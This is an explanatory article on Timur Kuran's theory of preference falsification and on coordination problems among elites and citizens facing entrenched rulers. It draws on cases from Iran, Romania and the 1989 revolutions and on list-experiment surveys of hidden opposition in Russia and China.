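# Preference Falsification and Elite Coordination Against Rulers Who Entrench Themselves

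## Private opposition, public support and the need to act together

Preference falsification, a term the economist Timur Kuran coined, means expressing in public a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social or political pressure. A private preference is what a person would choose in a secret ballot, and a public preference is what they say or do where others can see it. Free elections make private preferences public, at least roughly, every few years. When a ruler has made elections meaningless, nothing does this regularly, so he can stay in office and enlarge his powers even if most citizens, and many of his own officials, would vote him out in a secret ballot. Economists and political scientists have asked since the 1960s why people in that position so often do nothing. Much of their answer is that removing a ruler takes several people, and whether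 it is wise for any one of them to act depends on what the others will do.

### Citizens, elites and enforcers

"No dictator rules alone," Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of the economic literature on dictatorship. Citizens are the general population, whose main weapon is their number. Elites are the ministers, officers, legislators, judges and business leaders whose cooperation gives a ruler power. Enforcers are the soldiers, police and officials who carry out his orders against others. The groups overlap. For example, a general with a seat in the cabinet belongs to the elite and commands enforcers, and a conscript on leave is a citizen again. Using enforcers is also risky for a ruler. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reviews models in which an army used for repression gains the means to demand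 concessions from the ruler or overthrow him.

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011), whose data set many later studies use, defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. A coup succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet coup, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, counts as a failure. Plotters can also be civilians. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 but failed because he could not win support throughout the army.

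Powell and Thyne distinguish coups from revolutions, which are carried out by the masses. They therefore exclude the South Korean protests of 1960, which led to President Syngman Rhee's resignation without anyone in the government trying to seize power. The distinction is less clear in practice because mass protest can prompt a coup. Egorov and Sonin report that Dorsch and Maarek, two economists who studied sub-Saharan Africa, found that popular unrest made coups more likely.

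In entrenchment, a ruler who already holds office removes the means by which others could replace him, either at once or in steps. The quick form is the self-coup, in which a leader breaks the rules of his own government to keep or extend his power, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) identifies 147 verified self-coups between 1950 and 2022. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) calls the slow form "executive aggrandizement". An elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, through votes and laws, so that he can present each change as the will of the people. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges of the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law put the justice minister in charge of disciplining judges, and within six months more than 3,000 of them had lost their posts.

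In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) count quick and slow takeovers together, in both democracies and autocracies, and find 495 cases by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Their count overlaps with Goldsmith's, so adding the two would count some cases twice. Recent takeovers tend to be slow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the democratic recession of the past twenty years as largely one of elected leaders who gradually dismantle democracy.

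Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate by the political scientist Milan Svolik that coups brought down 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. The 303 probably include only rulers who left office by irregular means, so coups would account for a smaller share of all departures. Even so, a dictator has more to fear from insiders than from the public. A small cabinet is the easiest place to see what holds those insiders back.

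### Ten ministers

Suppose ten ministers serve a leader and all privately want him gone. If six or more refuse on the same morning to serve him, he falls. If five or fewer do, he survives and punishes them. Each minister must decide without seeing what the others decide.

Suppose a minister who takes part in a successful removal gains 10 in office and safety. The danger and effort of taking part subtract 4, whether or not the removal succeeds. A minister who stays out gets 0 in either case. If the leader survives, the minister's life goes on as before, and if the leader falls, the new government rewards only those who took part.

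| | Six or more act, and the leader falls | Five or fewer act, and he survives |
|---|---|---|
| The minister joins | 10 − 4 = 6 | −4 |
| The minister stays out | 0 | 0 |

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only his own. It is an equilibrium for nobody to act, because a minister who moved alone would go from 0 to −4. It is also an equilibrium for all ten to act, because a minister who stayed out while the other nine refused to serve would get 0 instead of 6. No number in between is an equilibrium. If three act, each of them could save himself 4 by dropping out, and if seven act, each of the remaining three could gain 6 by joining. The same ten people with the same wishes can therefore keep the leader for twenty years or remove him in a day. This is a coordination problem, in which everyone does better by doing what the others do,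 and one of the two things they might all do is much worse for them.

Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the others to do. A minister gains by joining if ten times the chance of success exceeds the penalty of 4, which means he must think it more than 40 per cent likely that at least five of his nine colleagues will act. If he thinks each colleague is equally likely to act, independently of the others, he needs to put that chance at about 46 per cent. If the leader doubles the penalty to 8, the figure rises to about 63 per cent. The ministers then need more confidence in one another before they act, even though their opinions of the leader are unchanged.

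Much larger groups have the same two equilibria. In Egorov and Sonin's model of revolution, a whole population chooses whether to revolt, and everyone knows what share must take part to win. Unless the regime is so weak that it falls by itself, or so strong that the entire population could not bring it down, "everyone revolts" and "no one revolts" are both equilibria.

### When those who stay out gain anyway

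Suppose one number in the example changes, so that every minister benefits equally from the leader's fall, whether or not they helped bring it about. The arbitrary arrests stop for everyone. A minister who stays out of a successful removal then gets the full 10 and loses nothing.

It is still an equilibrium for nobody to act, for the same reason as before, but it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to act. A minister who sees nine colleagues acting knows they can succeed without him, so he gets 10 by staying home and only 6 by joining. This is the free-rider problem, in which each person wants the action to succeed but would rather leave it to others.

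The ministers can still succeed. If exactly six act, the leader falls. None of the six drops out, because each knows the attempt would fail without him, and the other four are content to watch. Palfrey and Rosenthal first analyzed games of this kind in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, and showed that it is an equilibrium for just enough people to contribute. But there are 210 ways to choose six ministers out of ten, and every minister would like to be one of the four who don't act.

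Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, worked out what happens if the players cannot agree on who will act, so that all of them must act with the same probability. A minister then joins only if the chance that his own act is decisive, which requires exactly five of his nine colleagues to act, is at least the ratio of cost to benefit. That chance can never exceed about 26 per cent, but with a cost of 4 and a benefit of 10 it would have to be at least 40 per cent. So nobody acts, however optimistic each minister is about the others. If the cost falls to 2, success becomes possible, and in the best equilibrium each minister acts with a probability of about two-thirds and the leader falls roughly four times in five. If six ministers are still enough to remove him and the cost is still a fifth of the benefit, the chance of success shrinks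 as the group grows, and it is zero beyond 22 members. This supports the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests", but only for cases in which the number needed to succeed stays fixed.

In a real cabinet, a minister who stays out of a successful move against the ruler gets some of the benefits, but not all of them. In the table, a minister who is sure that all nine colleagues will act gets 6 by joining, so "all act" is stable only if waiting brings less than 6. Coups tend to meet this condition because the plotters can keep the vacant ministries for themselves. Revolutions tend not to, because a free press or an honest court benefits people who stayed home just as much. In *The paradox of revolution*, Tullock (1971) argued that revolutions should not happen, because one person in a large society has almost no effect on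 the outcome and loses something real by taking part. He thought this problem was much milder for coups, and that this was why dictatorships see more coups than revolutions.

In *Protests as strategic games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment among potential protesters in Hong Kong's antiauthoritarian movement. People who learned that others were more likely to turn out became less likely to go themselves, as free riders would. Most models of protest instead treat it as a coordination problem. Shadmehr (2021), in *Protest Puzzles*, argues that every protest involves both problems, and that the share of people needed for success determines which one dominates.

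Shadmehr's reasoning also applies to the cabinet, where six of the ten ministers must act. A minister's act is most likely to be decisive when each colleague acts with a probability of five-ninths, about 56 per cent. Below that figure, learning that his colleagues are more likely to act gives him more reason to join them, because the group is closer to the six it needs. Above it, the same news gives him more reason to leave the task to them. This turning point would come at a much lower probability if two ministers were enough, and at a much higher one if nine were needed. Shadmehr concludes that free riding dominates when the aim is modest, such as voicing dissatisfaction with corruption, and coordination dominates when the aim is to topple a strong regime.

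The explanation is neat, but it depends on reading the Hong Kong protest as one with a modest aim. It also requires people to care about their fellow citizens, since in his model the chance of being the deciding protester shrinks in proportion as the population grows. The coordination problem is a better starting point for explaining the removal of an entrenched ruler, which requires a great deal from many people at once. The free-rider problem still makes coordination harder, especially when more of the benefits go to everybody.

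### Coordination failure and common knowledge

A coordination failure is an outcome in which a ruler survives although he would fall if everyone who wants him gone acted together. If only five of the ten ministers wanted the leader out, his survival would not be a coordination failure, because the five would lose even if they acted together. The term applies whether ministers hold back because they fear nobody will follow or because they hope somebody else will remove him. Frightened ministers need only be confident that the others will act, but the same confidence may lead those hoping to free-ride to do less.

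People need to know more than what others want before they can count on them to act. Suppose a clerk secretly polls a cabinet of ten, finds that all of them oppose the leader, and slips a sealed copy of the result under each minister's door. Every minister now knows that the whole cabinet opposes the leader, but not that anyone else knows it. The finance minister may well reason that the interior minister still takes him for a loyalist, expects no help from him, and will therefore do nothing, so he does nothing either.

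If the clerk instead reads the same result aloud with all ten ministers in the room, each minister hears it, sees the others hear it, and sees that they see him. The result is now common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. No one has learned anything new about what his colleagues want, but the finance minister no longer has his reason for not acting.

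Knowing that others also oppose a ruler may not be enough to make anyone act. Egorov and Sonin point out that even without any uncertainty, a committed enemy of the regime may do best to stay at home when others stay at home. Ten ministers who know that they all oppose the leader can still do nothing, each waiting for another to go first, and the leader can use the time to dismiss two or three of them.

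Opposition may fail to stop a ruler even when all ten members of the cabinet privately share it and know that the others do too. In models of whole populations, the threshold for success is called critical regime strength. Regimes weaker than this fall, while stronger ones survive. In the cabinet, the threshold depends on what members risk by joining the opposition, what those who stay out can expect, how many must join, and what each member believes about the other nine, and a ruler who means to stay can influence all of these.

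## Preference falsification and sudden revolt

The ten ministers in the cabinet all had the same desire to see the leader gone and ran the same risk in acting. A whole population includes people who hate the government, people who mildly dislike it and people who support it, and nobody can tell them apart where speaking freely is dangerous. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models such a population to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including many of their leaders.

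Like Tullock, Kuran assumes that a single citizen cannot affect who governs. The citizens in his model therefore choose a side by considering only how others will treat them and how much they mind pretending.

### The price of pretending

Kuran puts every possible political order on a line from 0 to 1. The government stands at 0, the opposition stands at 1, and neither moves. Each ordinary citizen has a private preference x somewhere on the line and declares a public preference y, which he chooses to make this sum as large as possible:

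V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is reputational utility, the benefit or harm a person gets from being known to hold position y. It grows with the share of people who publicly take the same side, and is zero for anyone who sides with neither party. N is integrity utility, which is highest when a person says what he thinks and falls as his public position moves away from his private one. This loss is the cost of preference falsification.

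Kuran assumes that everyone eventually sides publicly with either the government or the opposition. If a citizen expects a share S of the population to side with the opposition, supporting the government gives him f(1 − S) + N(1 − x), and supporting the opposition gives him F(S) + N(x). The functions f and F are the rewards the government and the opposition can offer.

The numbers in this example are invented, as Kuran does not give these functions particular values. Suppose each side's reward is its share of public support plus 0.2, and integrity utility is 1 minus the distance between what a person thinks and what he says. Let x be a citizen's private preference, on a scale from 0 (the government's position) to 1 (the opposition's). If x is 0.7 and he expects 20 per cent of people to oppose the government openly, he gets 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.3 by supporting it and 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.1 by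 opposing it, so he supports it in public. If he expects 40 per cent, the totals are reversed and he opposes it openly. With these numbers, a citizen changes sides when the expected opposition reaches 1 − x, which for him is 30 per cent.

The threshold function gives, for each expected size of the opposition, the private preference above which people will join it. It slopes downward because the more opponents people expect, the less they have to dislike the government before they will say so. Kuran's model differs from Tullock's theory of revolution, in which people join whichever side offers them the greater reward, because it includes integrity. Kuran points out that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once when he began to lose, and that some held out at great risk after he had gone. His model accounts for this because the people who most sincerely preferred the Shah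 would have sacrificed the most integrity by pretending otherwise.

### Tipping points

The threshold function shows who would join the opposition at each expected size, and the distribution of private preferences gives the number of such people. Together they determine the opposition's actual size. The population is in equilibrium when the actual size equals the expected size.

In Kuran's starting case, if everyone expected 70 per cent of people to oppose the government, anyone with a private preference above 0.5 would join the opposition. Only 20 per cent of the population have preferences that strong, so the expectation would be wrong. The only expectation that would prove correct is that nobody will oppose the government, so nobody does.

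Kuran then changes the population in three steps. First, more people privately want change, as they might after an economic downturn. Next, the opposition becomes better able to reward its supporters, perhaps with money from abroad. Finally, private discontent rises again.

| Population | Open opposition today | Tipping point | Open opposition after a revolt | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
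| Starting case | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| More people privately want change | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The opposition can also reward supporters better | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Discontent then rises again | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |

All four populations look the same from outside, since nobody opposes the government in public. In the third, if something leads people to expect 15 per cent to oppose the government publicly, fewer than that are willing to do so, so expectations fall and the opposition shrinks back to nothing. If they expect 25 per cent, the people who most dislike the government speak out first, then those who dislike it a little less, until the whole population has declared against it. Kuran calls a sudden shift in public support a revolution if it exceeds 0.5.

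These shares are weighted by influence. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small number of influential people can bring about a revolution. The weighting allows a model that is otherwise about the public to include elites and enforcers.

Revolutionary potential is the size of the shift a revolt would bring, minus the jump in expectations needed to start it, divided by the largest shift possible. In the second population this is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and in the third it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The measure is rough because it trades the two quantities off one for one. A population that would tip after a jump of 0.25 and settle at 0.55 also scores 0.3, although a jump of 0.25 is surely more likely than one of 0.5. The measure also doesn't give the probability of any jump.

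Kuran concludes that discontent alone does not produce revolt. In the last population, a fifth of the people have a private preference of 1, the strongest opposition the model allows, and still nobody speaks out. He cites Snyder and Tilly's finding that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 was unrelated to mass discontent. Rewards and punishments alone may not be enough either. When Kuran gives the opposition much better rewards but leaves private preferences as they were in the starting case, open opposition rises from 0 to only 0.05 and stops there.

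### Ten citizens

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, restates the theory in a simpler form. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already oppose the ruler openly before he will do so. The idea comes from the sociologist Granovetter (1978), who used it to describe riots. His "instigators" have a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Others may wait until 80 or 90 per cent have joined, and he assigned 100 per cent to those who would never join.

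In a hypothetical country, ten citizens have thresholds for openly opposing the ruler of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first opposes the ruler whatever anyone else does, so open opposition is 10 per cent. The next two would join only if opposition reached 20 per cent, so the first remains the only dissenter.

Now suppose a bad encounter with the police lowers the second citizen's threshold from 20 to 10. He joins the first, and the opposition reaches 20 per cent. That is enough for the third citizen to join, which is enough for the fourth, and so on up to the ninth. Only the tenth holds out, so one person's slight change of mind has raised the number of dissenters from one to nine. A cascade is a run of defections like this, in which each one brings the next person to his threshold.

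Cascades are hard to foresee because they depend on small details of the whole sequence of thresholds. If the third citizen's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same change in the second citizen's threshold would have led to only two dissenters. Before the change, both countries had one open dissenter, so an observer who saw only public behaviour could not have told them apart.

The size of a revolt also depends on which citizens can see one another. After the second citizen's change of mind, nine of the ten revolt if everyone can see everyone else. Suppose instead that they live in two towns of five with no news passing between them, and each person judges by the share of his own town that is protesting. If the thresholds in one town are 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, all five people there revolt, and nobody in the other town does. If they are 0, 30, 50, 70 and 100, only the first citizen protests,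 and the other town again stays quiet.

With the invented rewards used earlier, a citizen with private preference x has a threshold of 1 − x, so the second citizen's threshold falls from 20 to 10 per cent if his private preference rises from 0.8 to 0.9. This small rise in one person's discontent starts the revolt. Kuran concluded in 1989 that rising discontent could prepare a revolution but could not start one by itself. That conclusion holds in his examples, where the government's rewards are large enough to silence even its fiercest private enemies, but it need not hold in a country that already has one fearless dissenter.

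### Iran, 1977–79

Kuran's main case is the fall of Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who left Iran in January 1979. In September 1977, the CIA concluded in a study of the country that the Shah's position was very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but its analysts took them for minor disturbances that the police could handle. Kuran draws this from later accounts of the Shah's fall, not from the study itself.

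People much closer to events also failed to foresee the Iranian revolution. In May 1978, when the Empress heard the name of the exiled cleric leading the opposition, she asked, "Who is this Khomeini?" In June the Shah still thought the demonstrators were a fanatical fringe, and the leaders of the pro-Soviet communist party agreed. Ayatollah Khomeini promised in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but that spring he told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. In December his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

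Kuran also counts the foreign governments that backed the Shah almost to the end, including the Soviet Union, China and Britain, among those who expected him to survive. Their support is weaker evidence, since a government may back an ally it expects to fall.

Iranians had been hiding their opinions. When the Shah founded a single party, Rastakhiz, four years before the revolution, most politically important people rushed to join it, and many said afterwards that they had resented having to. Senior officials criticized the lavish celebrations of 2,500 years of monarchy only among family and close friends. Several clerics who later became prominent had held back in public until the eve of the revolution, and some had served in organizations linked to the Shah's government.

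Kuran thinks the Shah started the cascade himself by easing repression. To forestall pressure from President Jimmy Carter, who was campaigning for human rights, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts. He also wavered over using force. All of this made open opposition safer, and each new critic gave the others a better idea of how many opponents the Shah had.

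Khomeini also tried to shape expectations. He used strikes and demonstrations to suggest that the whole country was against the Shah, and he told his followers that the soldiers in the 700,000-strong army were their brothers and should not be attacked, even if they opened fire.

Russia had no such leader in February 1917. Food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, idle soldiers and a march for Women's Day filled the streets of Petrograd on the same day, and within four days the crowd had brought down the Tsar.

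The new rulers of Iran went on to imprison or execute thousands of people who had demonstrated against the Shah. This is hard to explain with theories that attribute revolt to grievance alone, but Kuran's model can account for it. Once the revolution seemed likely to win, people who privately preferred the old order joined it for safety. The new regime could not tell them from its real supporters, and its leaders had just seen how quickly apparent loyalty could vanish.

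Most of this evidence about private opinion comes from after the revolution, when, as Kuran himself notes, people who had served the fallen regime had good reason to claim that they did so only out of fear. The evidence for the failures of prediction is stronger than the evidence for the hidden hatred that is supposed to explain them.

### Is surprise evidence?

*Now out of Never* explains past revolutions and also makes a claim about future ones, that if people hide their preferences, revolutions "will inevitably continue to catch the world by surprise". After the Arab uprisings of 2011, Kuran repeated in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate, that unforeseen revolts are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences openly.

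Kuran also explains why revolutions look inevitable in hindsight. The upheaval brings out grievances that people had been concealing, and historians can then pick the ones that suit their theory. Some have attributed the Russian Revolution to increasing strikes, although there were far fewer strikes in the decade before 1917 than in the decade before that. Others have blamed the Iranian Revolution on falling oil revenues after 1975, but the economic shocks of the 1970s also severely hurt certain groups in Turkey, Brazil and India, which had no revolution. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found the same bias in experiments. People who know an outcome overestimate what they and others could have known beforehand, and training reduces the error without removing it.

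This explains why hindsight misleads, but it does not confirm the theory. Kuran chose to study revolutions that nobody had anticipated, so the surprise is not evidence for his theory. Rival accounts also fit, since a regime might fall unexpectedly because the ruler lost his nerve or soldiers changed sides, even where everyone already knew how unpopular he was. Macy and Evtushenko, who study threshold models, list related models of audience booing, crime sprees and failed stock-market launches. A type of explanation that fits so many things needs separate evidence in each case.

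A better test would compare what people say in private and in public before a revolt. Kuran's theory requires a large gap between the two, then a jump in public opposition with a much smaller change in private opinion. A country where most people sincerely supported the government until shortly before it fell would be evidence against the theory. In 1989 Kuran hoped that opinion researchers at the Allensbach Institute in Germany, who were developing ways to detect hidden preferences, might make it possible to track a society's revolutionary potential. He added that publishing the result could set off a revolution or lead the government to act to prevent one.

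### Why the rulers of 1989 held back

*The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2016) argues that the surprise of 1989 was that communist governments allowed mass protests, rather than the protests themselves. Specialists on Eastern Europe had noted economic stagnation and worsening social conditions since the late 1970s, and by the mid-1980s some were forecasting popular upheavals. But they assumed that the governments would crush any revolt, as they had in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1981. For that reason, Western intelligence services in May 1988 still rated the chance of a serious challenge to communist rule over the next five years between remote and low.

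Slantchev and Matush object that cascade models leave out the state. A cascade starts with very few protesters, and a government with loyal police can disperse them. In the ten-citizen example, arresting the second dissenter would have stopped the cascade. Slantchev and Matush argue that the police in East Germany and Czechoslovakia did break up demonstrations when ordered to, and that Soviet troops fired on protesters in Lithuania. In their view, the communist governments chose not to give the order.

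Their own model explains why a ruler might choose this. He doesn't know who his opponents are, so his repression makes all political action riskier, including demonstrations in his favour. His supporters can stay at home because he survives if nobody acts, but his opponents have to act to get what they want. If he cannot repress harshly enough to deter them, he may face a crowd of determined opponents while his supporters stay at home. He may then do better to stop repressing altogether, which frightens his supporters into coming out to defend him.

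A ruler who eases repression is betting that he has enough supporters. If his opponents turn out to be less committed than he feared, he stays in power. If he has overestimated his support, he falls quietly. If both camps are large and determined, a violent conflict follows, which he may or may not survive. Slantchev and Matush find that only a fairly confident ruler makes this bet, while one whose position is already shaky keeps repressing as hard as he can.

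This fills a gap in Kuran's account. Kuran blames relaxed repression for the revolutions in France and Iran but does not model the ruler's reasons for relaxing it. The two theories also fit together, because a ruler whose subjects flatter him is likely to overestimate his support and make the bet when he shouldn't. The Shah is a less convincing example of such a gambler, since Kuran says he eased repression to avoid appearing to give way to the Americans.

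The evidence that the security forces would have obeyed in 1989 is not decisive either. Police who disperse a few hundred people may refuse to fire on a hundred thousand, like the crowds in Leipzig that autumn. In the Soviet bloc, only Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, gave the order to fire.

### Romania, December 1989

Hall's *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (2000) reconstructs the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu, whose government used substantial violence to save itself. Romania came close to the extreme case of preference falsification. Many people resented the regime, but few said so, and those who did were isolated. In late November 1989, two weeks after the Bulgarian communists removed their leader, the Romanian party congress unanimously re-elected Ceaușescu.

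The revolt began in Timișoara, where the authorities planned to evict László Tőkés, a pastor of the Hungarian minority, on 15 December. His parishioners gathered to stop them. Members of Baptist and Pentecostal churches joined in, and by that evening the crowd had grown from a few hundred to over a thousand. The next day students came from their dormitories, and the protest turned against the regime. On 17 December government forces opened fire and killed almost a hundred people.

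The growth of the crowd looks like a cascade, but the people who started it were members of a small church who knew one another, had a recognized leader and shared a grievance. Hall stresses this prior organization, which a list of personal thresholds leaves out. A parishioner may have a much lower threshold for protesting beside his own congregation than among strangers.

In Kuran's terms, Ceaușescu and his government then raised the expected size of the opposition themselves. The government sent officials to Timișoara's factories to blame the trouble on drunks and fascists, and many workers learned from these officials how much had happened. Within two days the workers were on strike. When Ceaușescu denounced the revolt on television on 20 December, the rest of the country learned of it. The next day he held a rally in Bucharest, and a national audience watched him falter as people in the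 crowd shouted "Timișoara". Broadcasters took almost three minutes to cut the transmission. Protests in several cities appeared to grow sharply afterwards.

Soldiers who had fired on 17 December had begun to hold back by the 19th, and army units withdrew from Timișoara on the 20th. On 22 December army units withdrew in Bucharest, which let protesters reach the party headquarters, and Ceaușescu fled by helicopter from the roof. This is evidence against the view that communist rulers could have saved themselves simply by ordering repression, although he might still have succeeded with better judgement. Hall thinks that if the protest had not spread beyond Timișoara, the regime could have isolated the city and crushed the protest later, as it had in Brașov in 1987.

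Hall finds that these events support several theories of revolution but do not favor any one of them. Expectations about what others would do mattered, and so did the church, the government's blunders and the army. He adds that a single case cannot settle the general question.

After Ceaușescu fled, his secret police tried to start a cascade in his favour. Small armed units opened fire in the main cities while false reports and simulated gunfire made them seem far more numerous. Hall argues that officers who believed he might return could rejoin his side for fear of punishment. More than 900 of the roughly 1,100 people who died in the revolution died in this campaign. It subsided sharply after 25 December, when the new leaders executed Ceaușescu and television showed his body.

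## Measuring hidden opposition

Kuran's theory requires a gap between private and public opinion. To look for it, researchers have to learn what people think while the ruler still holds power and people still have reason to hide their views. Asking directly may not work. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that fear or embarrassment distorts a survey answer only under certain conditions. The respondent must have someone in mind, such as the police or the interviewer, and believe that this person could learn the answer, prefers a particular answer, and could make someone suffer for a different one. A question about a dictator can easily meet all these conditions, so researchers look for ways to let people answer without revealing their individual views.

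### Counting without naming

The most common method is the list experiment, which researchers had earlier used to measure racism in the American South. They divide a sample at random into two groups. People in one group see a few harmless items and say how many apply to them, but not which. People in the other group do the same with a list that also includes the sensitive item. Since the groups are alike on average, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive item applies.

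*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a test from a January 2015 survey of about 1,600 Russians by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organization. One group saw the names of three party leaders and said how many they generally supported. The other saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's.

| | Average number supported |
|---|---|
| Three party leaders | 1.11 |
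| The same three and Putin | 1.92 |
| Difference | 0.81 |

The estimate is therefore that 81 per cent of Russians supported Putin. When the same survey asked directly, 86 per cent said they did.

The list does not protect people who support none of the four politicians, because answering "none" reveals that they do not support Putin. A frightened opponent may therefore answer "one" instead. In a 2015 policy memo, *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, the same researchers calculated how much such answers could inflate the estimate of his support. In the group that saw Putin's name, 37 per cent said they supported exactly one politician. If all of them actually supported none, his support would be only 44 per cent. The researchers thought this implausible, since some Russians must have supported Putin and nobody else on the list.

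List experiments are also imprecise, because only half the sample sees the sensitive item and the other items add noise. Suppose half the population supports the ruler and fear adds 10 points to the support measured by direct polls. By Blair and colleagues' formulas, a direct poll of 2,000 people would put support at about 60 per cent, give or take 2 points, while a list experiment of the same size would put it at about 50 per cent, give or take 8. The list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as the poll. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues analyzed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

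### Putin and Castro

Surveys in January and March 2015 put Putin's support at 79 to 81 per cent by list and 86 to 88 per cent by direct question. Frye and his co-authors concluded that most of it was sincere, partly because of a placebo test in which they showed people a list of foreign leaders with or without Fidel Castro. Russians had little reason to lie about Castro, yet his support was 60 per cent by direct question and 51 per cent by list, which suggests that the list method itself can lower estimates.

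In this error, called artificial deflation, people undercount when a list is longer. This may happen because a minor politician looks less appealing next to a prominent one, so respondents leave him out. Comparing lists of personal characteristics with and without "over 55" gave the same share of older people as a direct question, so the problem seemed limited to lists of politicians.

The researchers repeated the surveys in 2020 and 2021, around the poisoning and arrest of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and again in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They used placebo lists for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the Communist presidential candidate Pavel Grudinin, as well as Castro. Each list estimate in the table has a margin of error of roughly ±8 to 10 points.

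| Survey | Politician | Asked directly (%) | List estimate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88 | 79–80 | 8–9 |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63 | 40–44 | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22 | 23 | −1 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69 | 46–48 | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30 | 18 | 12 |
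| June 2022 | Putin | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54 | 40 | 14 |

On their own, the rows for Putin suggest that by 2021 about a fifth of Russians were hiding their opposition and fewer than half supported him. But the gaps for Castro and Brezhnev are just as large. If fear explains the gap for Putin, Russians must have been equally afraid to admit disliking two dead leaders, yet willing to say they supported a man the government had just arrested. Frye and colleagues find it more plausible that the lists deflate support and that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested. If so, the lists probably deflated Navalny's support too, and more than 22 per cent of Russians supported him.

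Changes in support over time are more informative than levels, provided that list experiments understate support by a similar amount each year. Between June 2021 and June 2022, Putin's support rose by 15 points in direct questions and by about as much in the list experiments. If people had only been pretending to back him in wartime, the direct figure should have risen more. This is good evidence of a real rise in support, at least early in the war, but it leaves out people who refused to be interviewed. In June 2022, 43 per cent of those approached took part, down from 54 per cent a year earlier, though the rate had been almost as low in November 2020.

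### How large the gap usually is

Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments across many subjects. For racial and religious prejudice, the average gap between the two methods was close to zero. But in 21 studies of support for authoritarian governments and their leaders, direct questions gave figures that were 14 percentage points higher on average, and half of such gaps should fall between about 5 and 24 points. In 13 studies of opposition to authoritarian governments, direct questions understated opposition by 8 points on average.

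The 14-point average probably overstates preference falsification. It measures falsification only if the list experiments work as intended, and deflation widens the gap when the sensitive item is support for the ruler. The authors report that 160 of the 166 lists they could check passed a standard test for design faults. But the Russian lists also passed the usual checks, and only the placebos revealed the deflation.

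When the sensitive item is opposition, deflation instead makes the list estimate of opposition too low. The 8-point figure is therefore harder to dismiss, even though it is smaller and its margin of error includes zero.

### The Chinese Communist Party

Surveys that ask directly usually find that more than 90 per cent of Chinese citizens support the government. In 2020, Carter, Carter and Schick tested this in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* with two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, matched to the census by age, gender, income and province.

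| Statement | Agreed when asked directly, June 2020 (%) | List estimate, both surveys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94 | 65–70 |
| The government works for the people | 91 | about 65 |
| China's system of government is the best I can think of | 86 | just over 50 |

The article gives the average gap as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another, both about twice the average that Blair and colleagues found. Carter and colleagues also describe the gap as nearly three times Russia's, but that comparison uses the 2015 Russian surveys. The Russian gaps in 2021 and 2022 were almost as large as the Chinese ones, and the placebo tests suggest that much of the Russian gap in those years was artificial. The article reports no placebo test of its own, so it is unclear how much of the Chinese gap reflects fear.

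The study treats its estimates as an upper bound on support for the Party, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list experiment either. It bases this partly on the finding that support was lower for China's system of government than for Xi, whom it would be riskier to reject. But respondents may just like Xi better than the system.

Deflation is less of a concern for the paper's evidence on protest. When asked directly, 64 per cent of respondents said they would not join a protest against the government, and 8 per cent of those, or about 5 per cent of the whole sample, gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent agreed that they would not protest because they were "afraid of the consequences". Deflation would have lowered that number. Careless answers could have raised it, since people who pick a number at random push any list estimate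 towards 50 per cent, and all the Chinese estimates moved that way. The paper reports that its results hold without inattentive respondents, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

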